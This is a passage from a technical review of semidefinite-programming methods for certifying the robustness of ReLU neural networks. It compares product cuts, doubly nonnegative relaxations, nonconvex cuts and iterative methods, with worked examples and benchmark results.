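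Combining the narrower bounds with the cuts gains 48 points on 9×100, about the sum of the 13 from the bounds alone and the 34 from the cuts alone. One reason may be that the cuts have l, u and u′ as coefficients, so narrower bounds make each cut stronger. On 6×100 the combination reaches 90%, one point below the limit set by the attack.

### Against β-CROWN

The 2022 paper's table lists β-CROWN at 69.9% on 6×100 and 62.0% on 9×100. Lan and colleagues took these figures from the literature, and they are not for the same set of images as the semidefinite results. *Beta-CROWN* reports results on 1,000 images, while the semidefinite methods were tested on 100. In the rerun on 100 images, β-CROWN certified 78% on 6×100 and 69% on 9×100.

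This changes the comparison most on the deeper network, 9×100. With symbolic bounds, the product cuts' lead over β-CROWN there shrinks from eight points to one image, though they still certify 12 more images on 6×100. With interval bounds, β-CROWN leads by 13 points on 9×100. β-CROWN is also much faster, taking 461 seconds per image on 9×100 against 10,800 for the semidefinite program with cuts, but it ran on different hardware, with a GPU.

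### What "from 0% to 82%" compares

The abstract of the 2022 paper states that, for networks of about 10,000 nodes, the method raised the certified fraction from 0% to 82%. The 82% is for 8×1024-0.1. The paper gives only a time for the layer relaxation on that network, with no certified fraction, so the abstract's 0% does not establish that the layer relaxation certified nothing there. The only 0% in that row is for the linear program with interval bounds. Two older semidefinite methods, the basic relaxation and a first-order solver called SDP-FO, also failed to verify any image.

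Three other methods in the same row did much better than 0%. A mixed-integer solver certified 67%, a method called AI2 certified 52%, and plain interval propagation, carried through to the output, certified 80%. Interval propagation needs the least computation of any verifier, yet it comes within two points of the semidefinite program with cuts. The network's training method, CROWN-IBP, aims at networks that are easy to verify, which helps explain this result. A year later, the same group ran the layer relaxation on this network, starting from narrower bounds, and certified 83% without product cuts.

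So the cuts' contribution is better measured by the abstract's other figure, an increase from 35% to 70% for networks of about 1,000 nodes, than by the 0%, which doesn't measure it. The increase is between the layer relaxation without cuts and with them on the 9×100 network, using symbolic bounds in both cases.

### Work since 2022

A brief literature search in October 2026 found no later paper on how to choose product cuts for ReLU verification. The same group moved to other ways of tightening the layer relaxation. In their 2023 paper on iterative relaxations, Lan and colleagues note that the product cuts could be added directly to their new programs. On that basis they call the new method provably tighter than the old one, a claim that holds only if the cuts are added.

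The branch-and-bound paper replaces the product cuts with linear constraints built from eigenvectors of the ReLU equations, then splits the range of the worst-violated one in two. Its results table leaves out the 2022 method, but a rough comparison is possible because its layer relaxation certifies 75% on 6×100 and 35% on 9×100, the same as the 2022 runs with symbolic bounds. Branch and bound raises these to 80% and 47%, while the product cuts reached 90% and 70%. But it takes less time than the product cuts, adding about a third to the layer relaxation's time on 6×100 and 40% on 9×100.

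*SDP-CROWN* (2025) avoids the selection problem altogether, since it has no list of cuts to choose from.

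## Requiring every pairwise product to be nonnegative

Lan and colleagues pick products from a long list and add them in batches. Brown and colleagues instead write an exact convex program for the verification problem, in which every pairwise product is nonnegative, and then relax the one constraint that makes it too hard to solve.

Their program represents each neuron by its positive part z and its negative part m, and splits the inputs the same way because they can be negative. Each inequality on the inputs gets a slack variable s, so x ≤ 1, for example, becomes x + s = 1. Any true run of the network then gives nonnegative numbers that satisfy a set of linear equations, with zm = 0 for every split variable. If the vector v contains a leading 1 followed by these numbers, the lifted matrix P = vvᵀ has no negative entries.

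### An exact convex program

The exact program puts four conditions on P:

- every linear equation holds on average;
- the square of every linear equation holds on average;
- P[zm] = 0 for every split variable;
- P is completely positive, which means that it is a sum of matrices wwᵀ in which no vector w has a negative entry.

The semidefinite condition alone allows z, m or s to be negative in some scenarios as long as its average is nonnegative. A completely positive matrix comes from scenarios with no negative values.

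The squared equations are included because a linear equation alone constrains only an average. For example, z − m = 1 holds on average if z − m is 3 in one scenario and −1 in another, equally likely one. Adding the squared equation requires the average of (z − m)² to be 1. The variance of z − m is then 1 − 1 = 0, so z − m equals 1 in every scenario. Brown and colleagues use the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to prove this for any linear equation. The proof needs only the semidefinite condition, so the squared equations have the same effect after the relaxation.

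In every scenario of a completely positive P, the slacks are nonnegative, so the input lies in the allowed region, and the squares make the network's equations hold. The products zm are nonnegative and average to zero, so zm = 0 in every scenario. Each scenario is therefore a true run, and the objective, as an average of true outputs, cannot be lower than the true minimum. The run that attains the true minimum also gives a feasible matrix, so the two minima are equal and the formulation is exact.

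The remaining case is a vector w whose leading entry is 0, so that it describes a direction instead of a scenario. Because the input region is bounded, the input part of w must be zero. The next layer's equations then give z = m, and since zm = 0, both are zero. The same argument applies to each later layer. Brown and colleagues take the whole result from a 2009 theorem by Samuel Burer, which assumes this kind of boundedness.

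### The doubly nonnegative relaxation

The program is convex but still hard to solve, because it solves an NP-hard problem exactly. Its objective and equations are linear, so all the difficulty comes from the complete positivity constraint. Zhang, Papalia and colleagues (2026), in *(DNN)²*, point out that even checking whether a matrix is completely positive is NP-hard.

Brown and colleagues replace complete positivity with conditions a solver can handle, requiring P to be positive semidefinite and to have no negative entries. Matrices with both properties are called doubly nonnegative. They form the first level of a hierarchy by Pablo Parrilo, a sequence of semidefinite programs that approximate complete positivity more closely and grow larger at each level.

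The two notions coincide for matrices with up to four rows but can differ with five. For example, suppose five quantities are arranged in a ring, each with an average square of 1. Neighbours have an average product of 0.6, and all other pairs have an average product of 0. The matrix of these averages is positive semidefinite and has nonnegative entries, but no set of scenarios with nonnegative values produces it. In such scenarios, two quantities that are not neighbours could never both be positive, because their average product is 0. Each scenario would therefore have at most two positive values, and if there were two, they would be neighbours. A product of two numbers is at most half the sum of their squares, so the five neighbouring products could add up to at most 2.5 on average, but in the matrix they add up to 3.

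For a ReLU, P[zm] can likewise be zero because zm is positive in one scenario and negative in another. Requiring nonnegative entries restricts this cancellation but doesn't always prevent it.

In the dual, the leftover quadratic can now be a sum of squares plus any products of two variables with positive coefficients, such as 3m₁m₂, because the new constraints require these products to be nonnegative on average.

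Requiring every pairwise product to be nonnegative makes some earlier cuts unnecessary. Suppose interval propagation gives a neuron in the first hidden layer the bounds L < 0 and U > 0. Then U − a is a sum of input slacks with nonnegative weights, so P[z(U − a)] is a weighted sum of nonnegative entries and is itself nonnegative. Since za = z² − zm and P[zm] = 0, this gives P[z²] ≤ U·P[z]. The same argument with m and a − L gives P[m²] ≤ −L·P[m]. In the single-neuron case, these two inequalities gave the triangle's upper line, so the relaxation enforces that line as an upper bound for every neuron in the first hidden layer, even if we don't supply L and U.

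This argument fails in deeper layers. The slack in an upper bound on z is U − a − m, which is not a sum of nonnegative variables because m is subtracted. Bounds on hidden neurons can therefore still tighten the program there, and Brown and colleagues suggest adding each one with its own slack variable and squared equation.

The extra variables don't have to enlarge the matrix. If each input is shifted so that its lower bound is zero, it doesn't need to be split, and every m and s is a linear function of the inputs and the z's. The relaxation then uses a matrix of the basic size, omits the hidden-layer bounds, and requires all pairwise products of the z's, m's and slacks to be nonnegative. For the 6×100 network, there are 2,568 nonnegative quantities and about 3.3 million products. Many of these products combine quantities from distant layers, and the layer relaxation has no matrix entries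 for them.

### What the ablations measure

Brown and colleagues tested the relaxation on 100 random networks with two inputs, one hidden layer of ten neurons and one output. They drew weights and biases uniformly between −1 and 1, let both inputs range from −1 to 0.1, and computed the true minimum of the output with a mixed-integer solver. They then removed one group of constraints at a time and measured the relative error of the bound.

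When P's entries were not required to be nonnegative, the relative errors ranged from 243 to 51,000. Without the squares of the network's equations, they ranged from 63 to 40,000. Removing the linear input equations had the smallest effect, and the bound was sometimes still exact.

The two large ranges are probably not relaxation gaps, because both reduced programs are unbounded below on almost all of these networks. Without the network squares, a neuron with pre-activation a can have z = 2t and m = 0 in one scenario, and z = 0 and m = 2(t − a) in another. The averages are z = t and m = t − a, so z − m = a however large t is. If the neuron's output weight is negative, the output falls without limit as t grows.

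Without the requirement that entries be nonnegative, an input can be R above its average in one scenario and R below it in the other. Both values may lie far outside the region, since the slacks must be nonnegative only on average. Neurons with negative output weights can follow the ReLU exactly, so their average output grows with R. The other neurons can keep a fixed average by being always active or always inactive, so the network's output again has no lower limit. Only about one random network in a thousand has all ten output weights nonnegative, so the reported errors most likely reflect where the solver stopped.

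The ablation therefore shows that this formulation needs the nonnegative entries, but it doesn't measure how much they add to the basic relaxation. The basic relaxation also lacks most of them, but it still gives a finite bound because it includes the squared input bound, which is the product of two slacks and so is one of the entries the ablation removes.

The input equations matter less because their squares alone still bound the average of each input. In these tests, the equations for each input x are x + s = 0.1 and −x + s′ = 1. If only the square of the first remains, the average of (x + s)² is 0.01, so the average of x + s is at most 0.1. Since s is nonnegative on average, x still averages at most 0.1. By the same argument, the square of the second equation keeps the average of x at or above −1.

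### Comparison with earlier programs

On the same networks, the doubly nonnegative relaxation usually gave the tightest bound and was often exact. The programs of Batten and colleagues and of Fazlyab and colleagues were sometimes exact, and the basic relaxation never was. All three had median gaps orders of magnitude larger than the doubly nonnegative relaxation did.

Brown and colleagues attribute these gaps to constraints that the earlier programs omit, including the squares of the network's equations. Omitting the squares does not explain the gap in the basic relaxation. Its matrix has no separate row for m, which is shorthand for z − a, so z − m = a holds automatically in every scenario. Brown and colleagues rewrite the program with m as a separate variable, add only the linear equation, and call the two versions equivalent. This change preserves the exact problem but loosens the relaxation.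 For the earlier pair of neurons, whose true maximum is 2, the rewritten program allows values arbitrarily close to 4, compared with 2.414 for the original.

This probably did not affect the measurements. The rewritten version of Fazlyab and colleagues' program has no finite minimum on nearly all the test networks, for the same reason as the program without network squares. Some of the reported bounds were exact, so the experiments presumably used the original version. If so, the comparison is good evidence that the missing products matter, at least on networks with ten hidden neurons and random weights.

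### The coupling constraint from robust control

Fazlyab and colleagues' inequality for each pair of neurons already contains some of these products. Control theorists speak of a repeated nonlinearity when the same function acts on many signals, as the ReLU does in a network. Because the ReLU's slope lies between 0 and 1, any two neurons i and j satisfy

(zᵢ − zⱼ)((zᵢ − zⱼ) − (aᵢ − aⱼ)) ≤ 0.

The second factor is mᵢ − mⱼ. Expanding gives zᵢmᵢ + zⱼmⱼ − zᵢmⱼ − zⱼmᵢ ≤ 0, and because the first two terms are zero,

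zᵢmⱼ + zⱼmᵢ ≥ 0.

The doubly nonnegative relaxation requires each of the two terms to be nonnegative. Brown and colleagues treat constraining their sum as equivalent because either zᵢ or mᵢ is zero in an actual run of the network, but in the relaxation one term can be negative if the other offsets it.

Take two neurons that each have one input between −4 and 4, and two equally likely scenarios:

| Scenario | a₁ | z₁ | m₁ | a₂ | z₂ | m₂ |
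|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | −1 | 4 | 3 | −1 |
| B | −1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 |

All the averages of z and m are nonnegative, z₁m₁ and z₂m₂ average to zero, and the squared bounds hold. The average of z₂m₁ is 0.5 and that of z₁m₂ is −0.25. The matrix satisfies the coupling constraint because their sum is positive, but it is infeasible for the doubly nonnegative relaxation because the second average is negative. The coupling constraint also does not limit z₁z₂, m₁m₂ or products with input slacks, including the ones that lowered the bound in the earlier two-neuron example.

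Azuma and colleagues leave the coupling constraints out of their 2025 exactness proofs. Their results still hold with the constraints included, because adding valid constraints to an exact relaxation keeps it exact. For a single neuron, their theorem requires the midpoint of the pre-activation interval to be nonnegative, that is, u ≥ −l. This condition is stronger than necessary, since the one-neuron formula is exact whenever u is positive and l ≥ −3u.

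Their theorem for ellipsoidal input regions has no such condition, and it is false in general as printed. With one input, an ellipsoid is an interval, and on the interval from −4 to 1 the relaxation's maximum is 25/24, while the true maximum is 1. The proof projects the optimal vectors onto a line but keeps certain coefficients fixed, even though they depend on those vectors. The theorem may still hold with a condition on the centre.

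Products of more than two constraints can tighten the relaxation further, but they need a larger matrix, since P has no entry for a product of three variables. The usual choice, called an order-2 relaxation, has a row for every product of up to two variables. For 200 variables, it has 20,301 rows instead of 201. It is exact for the neuron on the interval from −4 to 1. Both z²(1 − x) and z(1 − x)² are nonnegative there, and with zm = 0 they add up to z(1 − x), which equals z(1 − z). Since 1 − z = (1 − z)² + z(1 − z), z is at most 1. Azuma, Kim and Yamashita (2026), in *Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations for One-Layer ReLU Network Verification*, prove exactness for some networks with one hidden layer, using a small order-2 program for each neuron or pair of neurons. Each neuron that can switch between active and inactive may share inputs with at most one other such neuron. The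 shared inputs must reach both neurons through the same weighted sum, up to a factor, and must never determine by themselves whether either neuron is active. The objective may depend on the inputs only through the corresponding sums. The earlier pair does not meet these conditions, because one neuron receives x₁ + x₂ and the other x₁ − x₂. An ordinary fully connected layer does not meet them either, because every neuron shares its inputs with all the others.

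### Solving the relaxation with two numbers per variable

Zhang and colleagues try to make the doubly nonnegative relaxation practical to solve using a technique Burer and Monteiro proposed in 2003. They write P = YYᵀ, where Y has one row for each variable and only two columns. Each variable becomes a vector in the plane, and each entry of P is the dot product of two such vectors. P is then positive semidefinite, and a problem with n variables has 2n unknowns instead of the full matrix's n(n + 1)/2. Every dot product must still be nonnegative, so the number of constraints still grows as n².

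The drawback is that the problem is no longer convex. A local solver may stop at a point that is not the global minimum and return a value that is too high. A verifier that uses this value as a lower bound can certify an unsafe network.

With two columns, the value can never be below the true minimum. Vectors in the plane whose dot products are all nonnegative fit inside a right angle. Rotating them into the positive quadrant leaves P unchanged and makes every entry of Y nonnegative, so P is completely positive. By the exactness argument, P then describes a mixture of at most two true runs of the network. The two-column program therefore searches over real inputs, much as an attack does, and matching the true minimum means it found the worst input. The result is a certificate only with a separate proof of global optimality.

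That proof consists of multipliers for the constraints, chosen so that the leftover matrix S is positive semidefinite and SY = 0. For the basic relaxation, the multipliers at a solution are generally unique, so we can solve a linear system for S and check whether its smallest eigenvalue is nonnegative. The multipliers are not unique when every pairwise product must be nonnegative. In a true run, each neuron has z = 0 or m = 0, and the vector for that variable is zero. Its dot products with all the other vectors are therefore zero, so hundreds of constraints are active at once. They all act on the same two coordinates, so many combinations of multipliers balance them equally well. The solver returns one, and its S may have a negative eigenvalue even though another choice would give a valid proof.

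Zhang and colleagues look for the valid multipliers that maximize the smallest eigenvalue of S. If that eigenvalue reaches zero, the solution is globally optimal. The search is a semidefinite program of the same size as the relaxation. It can stop at the first valid proof, but they used an interior-point solver in their experiments and left a faster search to future work.

If the largest possible value is negative, the solution is not optimal, provided that the relaxation meets a regularity condition such as Slater's, which requires a strictly feasible point. The relaxation as Brown and colleagues write it has no such point, because every squared equation forces P to have a zero eigenvalue. A negative value therefore rules out optimality only if some other regularity condition holds.

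On 100 random networks of the kind that Brown and colleagues used, the two-column method matched the exact minimum in 95% of cases, and the certificate search confirmed each of them. Zhang and colleagues then varied the width and depth, testing 100 networks for each configuration. The method recovered the relaxation's optimum in 84% to 100% of cases, depending on the configuration, while the basic relaxation became looser as the networks grew. In 0.075% of queries, the value was exact but the certificate search timed out. The relaxation was exact in all but two instances, so nearly all the misses were failures of the local search. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding columns to Y to avoid these failures. It is unknown whether the relaxation stays exact for larger, trained networks.

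The timing test used a toy network with k inputs, k hidden layers of k neurons and k outputs, where every weight is 1 and every bias is 0. The two-column method was slower than the interior-point solver MOSEK for small k, but its running time grew roughly linearly with k, while MOSEK's rose steeply. At k = 11, with 143 neurons, MOSEK ran out of memory.

This comparison is close to a best case for the new method. The input region was a single point, so one run of the network already gives the answer. Zhang and colleagues start their solver from the run at the region's midpoint, which here is that same run. The comparison also leaves out the certificate search, a semidefinite program as large as the one that made MOSEK run out of memory.

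## Nonconvex cuts: pushing the matrix towards rank one

Products of pairs of constraints cannot always make the bound exact. In the two-neuron example, the bound is still 2.162 with all 78 products included, while the true maximum is 2. The relaxation dropped the condition that P have rank one, and nonconvex cuts try to restore part of it.

### The missing half of the rank condition

As before, x is the column of neuron values and X the block of their products. For any vector φ, the number s = φᵀx is a weighted sum of neuron values, and

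φᵀ(X − xxᵀ)φ = P[s²] − P[s]²

is the variance of s across the scenarios that P describes. The semidefinite condition keeps every such variance at zero or above. The missing half of the rank condition is φᵀ(X − xxᵀ)φ ≤ 0 for every φ, which keeps every variance at zero or below. With both halves, nothing varies between scenarios, and P describes a single run. It is enough to impose the missing half along the directions of a basis, because a positive semidefinite matrix that gives zero along a vector also sends that vector to zero.

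A convex program cannot enforce the missing half of the rank-one condition. If two matrices satisfy a convex constraint, so does their average. The matrices for two different runs of the network each have zero variance, but their average does not. Every valid convex constraint therefore allows all mixtures of true runs. These mixtures don't loosen the bound, since their output is an average of true outputs. The matrices that can loosen it are mixtures that need at least one scenario that is not a true run, and a nonconvex cut is useful if it removes some of these.

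### A single secant is a product of bounds

Saxena, Bonami and Lee (2008), in *Convex Relaxations of Non-Convex Mixed Integer Quadratically Constrained Programs*, developed a way to do this for general quadratic problems. They look at one direction φ at a time and plot P[s²] against P[s]. The missing half requires the point to lie on or below the parabola P[s²] = P[s]². If s is known to lie between l and u, the straight line through the parabola's points at l and u, called a secant, lies above the curve between them. This gives the convex constraint

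P[s²] ≤ (l + u)P[s] − lu.

Linearising (s − l)(u − s) ≥ 0 also gives the secant inequality. A single secant is thus a product cut, the squared bound applied to a weighted sum of neurons instead of one neuron. It can still tighten the program if l and u are newly computed and narrower than the existing bounds imply.

The new step is to split the interval [l, u] at a point θ. In a true run, s lies in [l, θ] or [θ, u], and a shorter secant applies in each case. A secant over a piece [ξ, ξ′] limits the variance of s to (P[s] − ξ)(ξ′ − P[s]), which is at most a quarter of the piece's squared width, so halving a piece cuts the worst-case error to a quarter.

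Saxena and colleagues place θ at the value of s in the current solution. Both shorter secants are exact there, so a solution with positive variance lies outside both pieces.

The split was tested on 129 problems, with an hour for each. The starting point was a linear relaxation with the products of variable bounds. Adding the semidefinite condition closed 24.80% of the remaining gap on average. This rose to 44.40% with single secants as well, and to 76.49% with cuts from the split. Without the semidefinite condition, the split closed only 41.54%.

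### What a split does to the two-neuron example

At the optimum of the two-neuron example, x₂ is 1 in one scenario and −1 in the other, so P[x₂] = 0 and P[x₂²] = 1. The single secant from −1 to 1 gives the squared input bound, P[x₂²] ≤ 1, which holds with equality.

We now split at x₂ = 0. The upper piece requires P[x₂²] ≤ P[x₂] and the lower piece requires P[x₂²] ≤ −P[x₂]. The optimum has P[x₂] = 0 and P[x₂²] = 1, so it violates both. But a convex program cannot require that at least one of the two hold. It can only use constraints that hold on both pieces, and these also hold at every average of a point from one piece and a point from the other. The pair (P[x₂], P[x₂²]) = (0, 1) is the average of (1, 1) in the upper piece and (−1, 1) in the lower one, so no cut that involves only x₂ and its square can exclude the optimum.

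A cut that involves the outputs can remove the relaxation's optimum of 2.414. On either piece, the relaxation allows z₁ + z₂ to reach at most about 2.19, so z₁ + z₂ ≤ 2.2 is a valid cut. One split closes just over half of the gap. As the number of pieces along x₂ grows, the bound approaches 2.10, which is tighter than the product cuts achieve. The rest of the gap remains because x₁ can still vary, and closing it takes a split along another direction.

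### Finding a cut with a linear program

A linear program can search for such cuts automatically. Burer and Saxena (2009), in *Old Wine in a New Bottle*, work through a small example. The task is to minimise

x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − (x₁² + x₂² + x₃²)/2

with each variable between 0 and 4 and 2x₁ + 3x₂ + 4x₃ ≤ 35. The semidefinite relaxation returns x₁ = x₂ = 4, P[x₃] = 3.75 and P[x₃²] = 15. These values describe a mixture in which x₃ is 4 with probability 15/16 and 0 otherwise. At x₃ = 4, the sum 2x₁ + 3x₂ + 4x₃ is 36, so that scenario is false, but the limit of 35 holds on average. The single secant over the whole range, P[x₃²] ≤ 4P[x₃], is satisfied with equality.

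Split at x₃ = 2. The lower piece has 2x₃ − P[x₃²] ≥ 0, and the upper piece has 6x₃ − 8 − P[x₃²] ≥ 0. The program looks for one inequality that follows from the constraints of each piece separately. Scaled to whole numbers, its answer is

58x₃ + 160 − 16x₁ − 24x₂ − 15P[x₃²] ≥ 0.

On the lower piece, the left side equals 15(2x₃ − P[x₃²]) + 16(4 − x₁) + 24(4 − x₂) + 28x₃. On the upper piece, it equals 15(6x₃ − 8 − P[x₃²]) + 8(35 − 2x₁ − 3x₂ − 4x₃). Every term is nonnegative on its own piece, so the cut is valid. The left side is −7.5 at the relaxed solution, so the cut excludes that solution. The proof uses the limit of 35 only on the upper piece, which lets the cut use the limit more strongly than the relaxation does.

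In general, the unknowns of this cut-generating linear program are the coefficients of the cut and the multipliers that prove the cut valid on each piece. The program minimises the cut's left side minus its right side at the current solution. If the minimum is negative, the resulting cut is valid and excludes that solution.

### The algorithm for ReLU networks

Ma and Sojoudi (2020), in *Strengthened SDP Verification of Neural Network Robustness via Non-Convex Cuts*, an earlier title of the paper that argued against product cuts, adapted the method to ReLU verification. For each rival class, their algorithm

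1. solves the basic relaxation;
2. computes the eigenvectors of X − xxᵀ whose eigenvalues exceed a threshold, since these are the directions of largest variance;
3. finds l and u for each eigenvector φ by minimising and maximising φᵀx over the relaxation, which takes two more semidefinite programs;
4. divides the range at Q equally spaced points and runs the cut-generating linear program on the Q + 1 pieces;
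5. adds the cuts it found, solves the relaxation again and returns to step 2.

The paper prints the matrix in step 2 with the opposite sign, but that matrix has no positive eigenvalues.

Ma and Sojoudi prove that equal spacing minimises the total area between the parabola and its secants. It does not always exclude the current solution, which may lie in the middle of a piece with a variance that the secant allows. For example, three equal pieces between −1 and 1 allow a variance of up to 1/9 at s = 0.

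A larger problem is that the linear program can only handle linear constraints, and the semidefinite condition amounts to infinitely many of them, qᵀPq ≥ 0 for every vector q. Ma and Sojoudi describe the program's constraints as a reformulation of the whole relaxation, on the ground that every constraint becomes linear in the entries of P, but this is true only of the constraints other than the semidefinite condition. Saxena and colleagues instead use a linear outer approximation, which includes only some of the inequalities.

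This difference determines the result in the two-neuron example. The only eigenvector with a positive eigenvalue corresponds to x₂ + (z₁ − z₂)/2. The optimum is the average of two points that share its value of x₁ and all its product entries. The first point has x₂ = 1, z₁ = 2 and z₂ = 0.414, and the second has x₂ = −1, z₁ = 0.414 and z₂ = 2. Both satisfy all the linear constraints of the basic relaxation and, for any number of pieces, the secant constraint for the piece they fall in. If the program includes only these constraints, no valid cut can separate the optimum, and the algorithm stops at 2.414. The semidefinite condition would rule out both points. For example, it requires P[z₁²] to be at least the square of P[z₁], but at the first point P[z₁²] is about 1.707 and P[z₁] is 2.

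### The penalty method

A simpler idea is to leave the constraints alone and subtract the variances from the objective, which favours matrices close to rank one. Ma and Sojoudi write the problem as a maximisation, and they correctly object that the penalised version is not convex, because its objective contains the convex squares (φᵀx)². They also object that its value might fall below the true maximum, but it cannot, because every true run of the network remains feasible and has zero variance.

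Ma and Sojoudi test a method from Luo, Bai and Peng's *Enhancing Semidefinite Relaxation for Quadratically Constrained Quadratic Programming via Penalty Methods* (2019), which solves a sequence of semidefinite programs and penalises only the variance of the objective, cᵀx. They print the penalty as the square root of cᵀ(xxᵀ − X)c. The semidefinite condition makes that quantity zero or negative, so the root is real only if the objective has the same value in every scenario.

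Such a constraint can make the bound exact. For the neuron z = max(x, 0) with x between −4 and 1, the basic relaxation gives an upper bound of 25/24 on z, but the true maximum is 1. If z cannot vary, then P[xz] = P[x]P[z], and the ReLU equation becomes P[z]² = P[x]P[z]. So z is either 0 or equal to the average of x, which is at most 1.

In the two-neuron example, the same constraint has no effect, because z₁ + z₂ is 2.414 in both scenarios at the optimum. Ma and Sojoudi expect this to be common, because relaxed solutions tend to have low rank and may already have no variance along c.

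### Results on the Iris data

Ma and Sojoudi tested the three methods on networks that classify the Iris dataset, which contains four measurements for each of 150 flowers from three species. The perturbation radius was 0.15 for the networks with 5 and 10 hidden layers and 0.075 for those with 15. The algorithm ran for at most ten iterations. The figures in brackets are trace gaps, each the sum of the variances of all neuron values.

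| Hidden layers | Dividing points Q | Basic relaxation | With nonconvex cuts | Penalty method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 100% (less than 0.001) | 100% (less than 0.001) | 100% (0.48) |
| 10 | 5 | 0% (31.15) | 80% (27.09) | 0% (20.42) |
| 15 | 5 | 0% (491.71) | 60% (61.1) | 0% (228.68) |
| 15 | 20 | 0% (513.71) | 100% (70.05) | 0% (198.79) |

The percentages are all multiples of 20, and the paper plots bounds for five flowers per network, so the rise from 0% to 80% probably represents four flowers. The cuts can therefore turn a failed certificate into a successful one, but the sample is too small to estimate how often.

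A smaller trace gap does not reliably mean a tighter bound. At 10 layers, the penalty method reduced the gap more than the cuts did but certified nothing. At 15 layers, using 20 dividing points instead of 5 left a larger gap but certified more flowers. A matrix can have large variances in neurons that hardly affect the bound, or small variances in a direction that loosens it considerably.

The cuts are slow to compute even at this size. For the network with 10 hidden layers, the algorithm took 143 to 166 seconds per flower, about 60% of it on the linear programs. Ma and Sojoudi expect specialised solvers to reduce this share, since the linear programs are sparse. But each program has an unknown for every entry of x and X, which for the 6×100 MNIST network means 826,254 unknowns for the cut alone. It also needs a constraint for each of these unknowns on every piece, and each eigenvector requires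 its own program.

### Whether the gap goes to zero

The abstract of the paper's later version claims that the relaxation gap falls to zero as the number of iterations grows. The lemma behind this claim assumes that the eigenvalue threshold is zero and the number of dividing points goes to infinity.

As with the batches of product cuts, the bound stays valid and never gets worse. The convergence argument needs two further steps, neither of which holds in general. The first is that a cut exists whenever X − xxᵀ has a positive eigenvalue. This fails in the two-neuron example if the linear program lacks the semidefinite condition. Even with that condition, it fails if the current solution is a mixture of true runs, although the bound is then already exact.

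The other step, that each cut strictly improves the bound, may fail. If the returned matrix has false values only in neurons that the objective ignores, a cut may exclude that matrix but leave another with the same objective value. Even if the bound improves at every iteration, it may level off before reaching the true value.

Saxena and colleagues prove a weaker but related result. They fix n orthogonal directions, one for each variable, and start from the semidefinite relaxation. For each direction in turn, they impose the missing half along that direction and take the convex hull of what remains. After the last direction, the result is the exact convex hull. This procedure requires the full hull at every step, whereas Ma and Sojoudi's algorithm adds a finite number of cuts and changes its directions from one iteration to the next. Saxena and colleagues expect that even optimising over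 the set for a single direction is NP-hard, and Ma and Sojoudi describe their own algorithm as exponential in the worst case.

### One constraint for each layer matrix

In their 2023 paper, Lan and colleagues avoid cut generation. They start from the layer relaxation and require one chosen quantity in each layer matrix to have zero variance:

vᵀ(P − xxᵀ)v = 0.

Here P is the matrix for two adjacent layers, x is its first column, including the leading 1, and v is a fixed vector.

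The objective depends only on the last hidden layer, so a constraint on the objective's variance affects only the last matrix. For the other matrices, Lan and colleagues use neurons that are always active. Let M be the sum of m = z − a over the always-active neurons in the later of the two layers. M is zero in any actual run of the network. The chosen quantity is δ − M for some constant δ, except for the last matrix, where it is cᵀx − M and cᵀx is now the objective.

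Most of these constraints reduce to linear ones. The layer relaxation already forces z = a on average for an always-active neuron, so M averages zero, and zero variance means P[M²] = 0. This is linear in the entries of P, so a convex program can include it directly. The program could even require P[m²] = 0 for each always-active neuron, which is stronger because errors with opposite signs can cancel in M. Only the constraint on the last matrix needs special treatment. If the last hidden layer has no always-active neurons, this is the constraint that Lan and colleagues attribute to Luo and colleagues.

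### The recursion

Lan and colleagues minimise the score difference, so the relaxed value lies below the true one, and tightening the relaxation raises it. Let y denote the chosen quantity in the last matrix, whose average equals the objective up to a constant. Given a guess δ, they solve an auxiliary semidefinite program over the layer relaxation with the added constraint P[y] ≥ δ. This program minimises P[(y − δ)²] plus a large weight (100,000 in the experiments) times the sum of the variances of the chosen quantities in the earlier matrices.

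The first guess is the layer relaxation's bound. Each later guess is δ + √ρ, where δ is the current guess and ρ is the optimal value of the auxiliary program. This never exceeds y*, the smallest objective value attainable under all the zero-variance constraints. The matrix that attains y* is feasible in the auxiliary program, where its objective value is (y* − δ)², so ρ is at most (y* − δ)² and δ + √ρ is at most y*. If ρ is zero, some matrix meets all the constraints and has y equal to δ in every scenario, so δ equals y*.

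Lan and colleagues prove that the bounds rise towards y* and stay valid. They do not prove convergence to the true worst value, because y* is still the optimum of a relaxation. In the two-neuron example, the objective already has no variance at the layer relaxation's optimum, so the bound stays at 2.414. Lan and colleagues observed convergence in finitely many iterations but leave bounding the number of iterations as an open question.

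In floating-point arithmetic, the square root can amplify small errors in ρ. If the true ρ is zero and the solver returns 10⁻⁶, the guess moves up by 10⁻³, past the value that the proof allows. This matters when the bound is very close to zero.

### Results of the iterative method

The auxiliary program is about the size of the layer relaxation. Lan and colleagues run it only for images that the layer relaxation fails to certify, and stop as soon as the bound turns positive. The table shows results for the first 100 images of each dataset, with solver time per image. CF-3×20 is a network with two hidden layers of 20 neurons for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and the radius for it is 2/255. The last column repeats the results of the same group's 2022 product cuts with symbolic bounds.

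| Network | Attack fails | Layer relaxation | Iterative method | Product cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP-Adv | 94% | 91% (1,866 s) | 92% (2,471 s) | 94% |
| MLP-LP | 80% | 80% (145 s) | 80% (203 s) | 80% |
| MLP-SDP | 84% | 84% (6,643 s) | 84% (10,612 s) | 84% |
| 6×100 | 91% | 75% (1,414 s) | 83% (3,749 s) | 90% |
| 9×100 | 86% | 35% (446 s) | 47% (625 s) | 70% |
| 6×200 | 96% | 92% (3,180 s) | 94% (5,597 s) | – |
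| 8×1024-0.1 | 89% | 83% (1,883 s) | 86% (2,509 s) | – |
| 8×1024-0.3 | 34% | 28% (404 s) | 33% (817 s) | – |
| CF-3×20 | 20% | 17% (3,663 s) | 18% (4,264 s) | – |

The iterative method certified more images than the layer relaxation on every network where the layer relaxation had not already reached the limit set by the attack. The largest gain was 12 points, on 9×100, where it took 40% more time. On a separate MNIST network with two hidden layers of 50 neurons, it certified the most images at every radius from 0.01 to 0.09. It took about twice as long as the layer relaxation there but was faster than the basic relaxation.

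The 2023 paper does not report the product cuts alongside these results, but the comparison is fair because the layer relaxation certifies the same fraction of images in both studies on all five shared networks. Product cuts did better than the iterative method on three of these networks and equally well on the other two. They took longer on 9×100, adding 52% to the layer relaxation's time, although that figure comes from runs with interval bounds. On 6×100 they added 74%, while the iterative method added 165%. The reported iteration counts do not explain the 165% increase, because an average of 0.5 iterations at 276 seconds each comes to about 140 seconds, while the total time rose by 2,335 seconds.

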